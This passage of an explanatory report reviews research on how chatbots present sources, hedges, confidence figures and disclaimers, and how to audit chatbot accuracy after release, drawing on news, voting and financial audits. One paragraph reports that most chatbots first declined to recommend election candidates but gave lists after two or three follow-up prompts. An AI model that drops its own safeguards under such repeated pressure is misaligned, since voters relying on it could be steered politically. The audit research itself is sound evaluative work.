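The links in that experiment were real and relevant, yet 189 of the 308 people never opened one. Three other studies also recorded clicks. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used data from a browsing panel to study AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) observed users of several chat products, and *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) examined logs from tools for researchers.

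| Setting | How often people opened a source |
|---|---|
| Google searches with an AI Overview | 1% of visits |
| User study of chat products | about 12% for ChatGPT, the highest |
| Reports from a tool that finds scientific papers | at least 15% of reports |
| Online experiment, factual questions (2025) | 26% of replies |
| Online experiment, medical questions (2024) | 31–35% of replies |
| Sessions in which 16 people thought aloud | 64% |

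The last figure comes from a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, in which participants described their thinking as they worked. The units differ, but people clicked far more in experiments than in ordinary searches, so experiments probably overstate how much links help in daily use.

Users can open a source and still get the answer wrong. When the AI in the 2025 experiment was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may reflect how careful they were.

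It is probably better to show the supporting passage beside the claim, so people can check it without leaving the chat. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users, who preferred excerpts and drop-down panels because these take less effort than opening a page. In the user study of chat products, people hovered over about 22% of ChatGPT's references, almost twice as many as they clicked.

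More links also add clutter. *Sources of Truth* (2026) collected answers to English questions about mental health from ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, and the median answer from each had 10 to 12 citations. Few people will check a dozen links for one answer. The museum could show one passage for the claim a visitor is most likely to act on and put the rest behind a button. It also needs to check that the passage supports the claim, since *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) warns that citations can create an illusion of evidence.

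### Confidence in words

The 2024 medical experiment also tested hedges. One group saw replies that sometimes began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and another saw general phrases such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". Kim and colleagues hedged half the replies at random, so the hedges were unrelated to whether the answers were right.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
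|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct decisions | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges led people to make more correct decisions but made them less willing to use the system. The effects of general hedges were too small to distinguish from chance. People without the AI did best, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

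Hedging would help less with a more accurate model. In the first-person group, a hedge raised the share of correct decisions from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. On these figures, a hedge improves decisions overall only if the answer has less than about a 74% chance of being right. This estimate is rough because it rests on small differences, but a product that is usually right shouldn't hedge every answer.

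Small changes in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% when it began "I'm pretty confident it's". A developer who lets the model choose freely among such phrases can't predict how people will read them, so it is safer to test a few with users and assign each to a range of confidence.

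In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) examined whether readers can infer a model's confidence from its prose. In total, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was right. The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than chance.

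The researchers then had the models write versions that said they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Readers' estimates became more accurate when the analysis included only cases where the wording matched the model's confidence. But on the multiple-choice questions, where people also chose an answer, their choices did not improve. Most of them lacked the knowledge to find a better answer. Across those experiments, when people chose a different answer from the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

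The medical experiment had a better result, probably because people could search the web. A hedge is more useful if it comes with a next step, such as reading a source or asking someone.

### Confidence in numbers

People disagree about what confidence percentages mean, even though percentages look more precise than words. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed took "85% confident" to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others took such a figure to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the source. One person thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

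In the main experiment, 5,151 US adults each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a drug dose. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with no indicator or with one such as a confidence label, a percentage or source icons. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether the answer was right.

Confidence indicators had little effect. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high confidence at 3.77 and those marked low confidence at 3.62. Initial trust was lowest with percentages, although most interviewees had said they preferred them. Once people knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer mattered.

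An unreliable indicator can damage trust, however. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points on average after they learned the answer was right and fell by 1.42 after they learned it was wrong. It fell furthest when the wrong answer had been marked as high-confidence. The experiment measured impressions of a single screenshot, so it can't show whether any display leads to better decisions. A developer who uses percentages should first check that they match the model's accuracy, then explain them in plain words, such as "about 7 in 10 answers like this are right".

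### Mark the doubtful passage

Marking a single sentence shows the reader where to look, which a warning about the whole reply cannot do. The 2025 experiment produced some evidence for this by accident, because three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

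People answered correctly 30.3% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it didn't. The contradictions appeared in only three questions, which may have been easier in other ways. Still, software that finds and highlights such contradictions is promising, because readers can check them immediately.

Highlighting what the model is unsure of is riskier. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which such highlighting made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones. Part of the reason is that the underlying confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones imperfectly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts their AUROC at 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions.

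Suppose 40 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and the software highlights 70% of the wrong claims and 25% of the right ones. It will highlight 28 wrong claims and 240 right ones. Because about 90% of the highlighted claims will be right, readers will soon learn to ignore the highlighting. A developer could instead highlight only the least certain claims that a reader might act on, such as doses, prices and dates.

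### Longer answers are more convincing

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words. People trusted the long versions most but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.54, compared with 0.57 for the nine-word version).

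For a simple factual question, a short answer with a supporting passage is a good default, and the user can ask for more. The short answer should still include any condition that changes what the user should do.

### Permanent warnings and vanishing disclaimers

Many chat products show a permanent line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". It takes up little space and adds no delay, but it is the same for every answer, so it doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Most users already know that chatbots make mistakes. In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that 81% had noticed a false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days. People also tend to stop noticing a message that never changes.

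A developer should test whether the line changes behaviour. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the review by Analysis Group's researchers, lists a trial with a suitable design, in which Kıyak and colleagues compared medical students who saw this warning with others who didn't. The museum could do the same with visitors and count how many right and wrong answers each group accepts.

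Models can also include warnings in the reply itself, though in medicine this seems to have become rarer. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released between 2022 and 2025 500 medical questions, each three times. They counted replies that said the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one. The share fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

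The decline is less dramatic than it looks. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave disclaimers in 80.7% of its replies about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication, so the rate for medication could hardly fall further. The researchers also report a fall from 19.6% to 1.05% for questions about medical images, but their figures for the four 2025 models average about 10%, because Gemini 2.0 Flash still used disclaimers often.

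The count also left out advice to see a doctor, which remained common. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) sent 227 patient questions to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 replies advised consulting a professional. "See a doctor today" is more useful than "I am not a doctor" because it tells the patient what to do.

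Other studies found explicit disclaimers far more often than Sharma and colleagues did. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy* reports them in 60% to 97% of replies about hip X-rays, depending on the model. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, which tested newer models on back pain, found health disclaimers in 82.8% of replies to text questions and 28% of replies about images. The rate evidently depends heavily on the questions and on what researchers count as a disclaimer, so no single figure describes medical chatbots in general.

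Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical reply, adapted to the seriousness of the case. Adapting it makes sense, but a warning in every reply could become as easy to ignore as the permanent line. Nearly every reply in the July 2025 study already included a referral. Only 27 of the 908 lacked one, so at least 91% of the replies to low-urgency questions recommended a professional in some form. However, the models used more urgent wording for more urgent cases.

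Disclaimers can also be a poor guide to which answers are risky. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, DeepSeek R1's disclaimers had almost no correlation with how often its answers were potentially harmful, so they would have given patients almost no help in deciding which advice to check.

### Separate drafting from fact-finding

Stories, letters and factual answers all look alike in a chat window. Separate modes would make the difference visible but would not suit the many requests that need more than one. None of the experiments above tested separate modes, so the argument for them is based on how people use these products.

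A display that shows where each fact came from may work better than a switch. Suppose museum staff ask for a press release based on their notes. Nine of the draft's 12 factual claims match the notes, and the model added the other three, including the year a donor died. The product could list those three beside the draft as "added and not checked", with a button to search for each. Staff would have three claims to check instead of 12, and the press release would stay free of hedges. A short story doesn't need this list unless the user asks which parts are true.

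The list will sometimes miss a claim, and people may assume that claims not on it are correct. The museum could test for this by planting errors in several drafts and counting how many of them staff catch with and without the list.

### One uncertain dose shown in four ways

Labetalol is a drug for high blood pressure. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, the correct reply gave a typical starting dose of 100 mg twice a day, and the wrong one gave 500 mg. Suppose a user asks about this dose, and the model's answer has a 70% chance of being right. The table applies the results above to 100 such users.

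| Display | What the evidence predicts |
|---|---|
| The dose, above a permanent "AI can make mistakes" line | Little change, since the line is the same for every answer |
| "I'm not sure, but it seems to be" and the dose | About 14 people follow a wrong dose instead of 17, and 8 reject a right one instead of 5 |
| The dose and "70% confident" | Slightly lower trust, and disagreement about what the figure means |
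| The dose with an explanation and links | About 23 people follow a wrong dose instead of 25, and 14 reject a right one instead of 15 |

The second row uses the 2024 experiment, and the fourth uses the 2025 one. Their starting points differ because the experiments used different questions, so only the changes within each row are comparable. Both experiments used questions with two possible answers, and people may be more careful when a question is about their own medicine.

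The hedge prevents the most harm here, since someone who wrongly doubts the dose can ask a pharmacist, while someone who takes five times the right amount may need hospital treatment. But 14 people in 100 still follow a wrong dose. No wording can make an answer with a 70% chance of being right good enough for a question that calls for 99% certainty, so the product should first search for the official leaflet and show the sentence that gives the dose. If it can't find the leaflet, it should say that it doesn't know the dose and tell the user to ask a pharmacist.

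## Audit the product after release

A laboratory score describes one model under fixed conditions, and those conditions change after release. The company may replace the model, rewrite the system prompt, refresh the search index or retune a safety filter. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists collected ChatGPT's answers in May and June 2025. By the time the results came out in October, the free version ran on a different model. Users also ask questions that test writers didn't anticipate. An audit therefore repeatedly tests the finished product on real questions. Developers' own tests on user traffic partly meet this need, but outsiders can't repeat them.

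### Plan the audit

1. Sample real questions. Draw them at random from the product's logs, remove personal details and keep the users' spelling and mistakes. Add extra questions on subjects where an error could do serious harm, and report those separately.
2. Write the reference answers before seeing any replies, and give each one a source and a date. "The museum closes at five" may be true only from 1 November. Graders should judge each reply by the facts on the day the product gave it.
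3. Use the interface people use, with its default settings and a new chat for each question.
4. Repeat the questions over several days.
5. Grade blind, so that graders don't know which product or version wrote a reply.
6. Publish the errors by severity, with the questions, dates and versions.

Audits need repeating because a chatbot's answers vary from day to day. If a chatbot gets a question wrong one day in ten, a one-day audit has a 10% chance of catching the error. A ten-day audit has a 65% chance of catching it at least once, if the days are independent. Consecutive days often aren't independent, because an outdated page in the search index can cause the same error all week, so it is better to spread the days out.

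More days can't replace more questions, however. Suppose the museum asks 100 questions on each of ten days and gets 60 wrong replies out of 1,000. Two very different problems could produce that total:

| | Six questions wrong every day | Sixty questions wrong once each |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong replies | 6% | 6% |
| Questions a one-day audit would catch | All 6 | About 6 of the 60 |
| Likely cause | A bad source or a missing fact | Variation in search results or wording |
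| Where to start | Correct the source | Make the search more reliable |

In the first case, the 1,000 replies cover only 100 questions, so the true share of visitor questions that the product gets wrong could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. Treating the replies as independent would give a misleadingly narrow range of 5% to 8%.

Staff should then fix the errors in order of severity. If 40 of the 60 errors are minor, such as a wrong year for a painting, 17 could cause somebody a wasted journey, and 3 concern allergens in the café, they should start with the allergen errors.

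It also helps to know how people would fare without the chatbot. NPR's propaganda test used search engines for this comparison since, as the political scientist Morgan Wack pointed out, traditional search was never perfectly useful or neutral either. The museum could ask some visitors to find the same answers on its website.

### Full Fact asks the same questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began publishing a benchmark of this kind in 2026. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, which comes to about 1,540 answers per chatbot. The questions range from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the answers by hand against five criteria:

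| Criterion | What the marker looks for |
|---|---|
| Factuality | Claims that are accurate and reflect the evidence |
| Transparency | Good sources, admitted uncertainty, and a clear line between fact and opinion |
| Timeliness | Current information, or a warning that it may be out of date |
| Consistency | The same answer in substance over time and across wordings |
| Civic responsibility | Balance on democratic questions, without amplifying misinformation |

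Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, or missed a change in a policy or a figure. Such errors can cost people money when the policy concerns a benefit.

Several chatbots also gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. For example, many adults in England pay prescription charges, while prescriptions are free in the other three nations. An answer that is right for England can mislead a reader in Wales, and a grader who checks it against an English source will mark it correct. Reference answers therefore need to specify a place as well as a date.

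Full Fact found fewer clear failures of consistency, only a handful, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. A high consistency score does not prove accuracy, because a chatbot can repeat the same outdated figure for seventy days. A changed answer may also be correct if the fact changed, and graders need dated references to tell.

Fact-checkers chose the benchmark's 22 questions for their public importance, and each question makes up 4.5% of the test. The benchmark is therefore good for finding kinds of failure but poor for estimating how often users meet them. For its benchmark on British public services, the Open Data Institute instead generated more than 22,000 pairs of questions and answers from the government's website and tested 11 models. This benchmark covers much more material, but its synthetic questions may be tidier than the ones people type.

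### News answers in 2025 and since

In the EBU study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions, taken from what audiences search for, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. An issue counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader or seriously affected another aspect of the answer, such as its sourcing.

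At least one significant issue appeared in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, while 20% of answers had significant accuracy problems. Gemini raised the total considerably, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with an average of about 34% for the other three assistants. Sourcing was a significant problem in 72% of Gemini's answers. Rates of significant accuracy problems were similar across all four assistants, between 18% and 22%.

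Many of the errors were out-of-date facts. Asked in late May who the Pope was, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis at least once, although he had died in April. Copilot did so in a reply that also gave the date of his death. The results depended heavily on the questions chosen. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

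The BBC had run a smaller study in December 2024, so its own results allow a comparison:

| Significant issue | First round (362 answers) | Second round (237 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |

The overall fall of 14 points is larger than its margin of error, which is about 8 points if the answers are independent. The 6-point fall in accuracy problems is within its margin of error and could be chance. The first round also used paid versions of at least three of the assistants, so the switch to free ones may hide some improvement. The second round had fewer fast-moving stories, which probably made it easier.

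Unlike in ordinary use, each prompt asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies lifted those blocks for the test. The journalists who marked the answers worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants were asked to use. Blind marking keeps them from favouring one assistant over another, but it can't correct for any strictness they may share about how assistants treat the news.

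No full repeat has replaced these figures yet. The EBU was still citing them in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

A more recent audit, Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), put 2,100 questions about each day's BBC reporting to six chatbots over 14 days in February. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right. But the questions were multiple choice, and accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points in a check where the chatbots had to write their own answers. When each question contained one false detail, GPT-5's accuracy was only 19%, and Grok 4 did best with 70%.

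The average also hid lower accuracy in Hindi, at 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five regional services. The chatbots read Hindi well enough, but their search often returned an English page on the same broad subject with a different figure. Across all languages, failed searches and substituted sources caused more than 70% of the errors. A developer who saw only the average might retrain the model instead of fixing the search index.

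### Voting answers before the US midterms

Voting rules are a hard test because deadlines may change between elections, making a previously correct answer wrong. The NPR article *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) describes an audit that the consultancy Dewey Square Group carried out for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG). The audit covered seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews.

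Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. The error rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If each product answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. In one example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

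IFPG also separately counted errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day. These made up 5.9% of answers, or about two-fifths of all errors. This figure is more useful than the overall error rate to someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot.

Anthropic replied that part of the test went through its API, the interface for developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG answered that it had compared Claude's API and web responses and found them similar. If so, the choice of interface can't explain an error rate of one in three. But IFPG made that comparison internally, and Anthropic only raised a possibility. Publishing the API and web answers to the same questions, asked on the same day, would show whether the interface affected the error rate.

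The same argument arose in 2024, when Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* criticised answers from Llama 2. Meta objected that Llama 2 was meant for developers and that the company's public product mostly sent people to election authorities. Auditors can avoid this dispute by testing the public product from the start.

In Anthropic's own checks before the election, Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web 92% of the time on more than 600 prompts about the midterms, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 95% of the time. A search can still return last year's deadline, so a developer needs to check the final answer too.

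McQue's story also covers a test of whether five chatbots would recommend candidates. All five declined at first, but after two or three prompts, such as one saying the user was in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini supplied a list. OpenAI objected that most voters don't use ChatGPT this way. That is a fair point about how often the failure occurs, but an audit that sends only one message per chat would have missed it.

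Other audits of election answers in 2026 produced much higher numbers. Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reported on one in September. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covered another, by the company Forum AI. Much of the spread probably comes from what each study counted:

| Audit | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
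|---|---|---|
| IFPG, October | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| IFPG, October | Anything wrong or outdated | 13.9% |
| Study reported by Nix | Incomplete or outdated | Nearly a third |
| Forum AI, May | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Forum AI, May | A failure of accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

The questions and the products differed as well, so the table can't show whether chatbots improved between May and October. Forum AI also relied on AI judges, and its *Introducing NewsBench* reports that they matched its experts' consensus 86% of the time.

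### How 57% of financial answers failed

Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, describes "Artificial Authority", a study by the British company Saturn. Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions about topics such as pensions, mortgages and inheritance tax, asking each question five times. The 17 models still in service failed 57% of the time.

A reply passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. This standard is very demanding. If a good reply needs eight such items, and a chatbot supplies each one 90% of the time independently, it will pass only 43% of the time, which happens to be Saturn's average. The breakdown of the failures shows what the strict standard caught (the last column applies each share to the 57%):

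| Main fault | Share of failures | Per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21 |
| Missing figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10 |
| Invented rule | 6.1% | 3.5 |
| Out-of-date guidance | 2.3% | 1.3 |
| All other faults | 36.1% | 21 |

More than half the failures were omissions, and at most about a quarter of the answers failed for some other reason, so "wrong most of the time" is a poor description. Omissions can still be expensive, for example if an answer about a tax relief leaves out the claim deadline. A strict standard is reasonable here if the headline describes that standard.

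The choice of questions affected the result just as much. The models failed 46% of the time on the easiest questions and 88% on the hardest, which combined several tax rules with exact figures. A test made only of the easiest or only of the hardest questions would have produced one of those rates, even with the same models and grading. Neither the 57% nor these figures estimate how often ordinary users get a bad answer, because that depends on what they ask.

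Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%, so the results of an audit also depend on which version is tested. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, passed 61% of the time. Saturn sells AI to financial advisers and benefits if general chatbots look unreliable. That is a good reason to ask for the questions and the marking scheme, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

### Watch the product between audits

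Even a good audit soon goes out of date, and a developer can't run one every week. User reports can reveal some of the errors that appear between audits. If users report one wrong reply in 50, ten reports in a week suggest about 500 errors. But the reporting rate is usually unknown, and it changes with the subject and the position of the report button, so reports are better for finding errors than for counting them. Users also won't report wrong replies that they believe.

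The museum could catch changes between versions by keeping a set of 200 questions and running it after every change to the model, system prompt, search index or filters. It should also run the set once a week, because a supplier may change something without notice. As in the comparison with search on and off, the total score can stay the same even when new errors appear, so staff should read every answer that has gone from right to wrong before they approve an update. They should replace some of the questions regularly so that nobody tunes the product to the set.

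Corrections also need a follow-up test. Full Fact (2026) asked several models about false claims and fake images circulating online, and found misinformation in their answers both before and after it published its fact checks. Reporting errors to the company may not be enough either. In 2024 AlgorithmWatch told the companies responsible about errors concerning two German state elections held on 1 September, then tested answers about a third election, held on 22 September, and found that only Microsoft's answers had changed.

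For each confirmed error, the museum should record the reply, the cause, the repair and the date the assistant passed a retest with a reworded question. If the error was serious, the museum should also tell the people who received the reply, where possible. The EBU notes that news organisations make mistakes too but have procedures for acknowledging and correcting them, and it argues that AI assistants should be equally accountable.

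### What law and public buyers require

Legal requirements for accuracy are general, and none of those below sets a permitted error rate. They may have changed since the dates given, so developers need current legal advice.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI under this rule in 2024 about a public figure's date of birth, and another in Norway in March 2025 about a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as murdering two of his children. A complaint is only a request for a regulator to act, so neither one establishes how accurate a chatbot has to be.

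In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit brought by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings about errors and to the fact that the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. Another court could decide differently if a reader believed the claim and acted on it. The activist Robby Starbuck settled a similar case with Meta in August 2025, without a ruling that other courts could follow, and sued Google that October.

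The US government has also made truthfulness a condition of its purchases through a July 2025 executive order, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and ideological neutrality. The first requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these requirements into their contracts. The order covers only federal purchases, but it may also affect the models companies offer the public. The New Republic cites a warning from the Brennan Center, a legal institute, that such a vague standard acts as a standing threat and leads companies to over-comply.

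Andrew Dudfield, Full Fact's head of AI, observed in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* that Britain has so far relied on broad principles instead of detailed rules.
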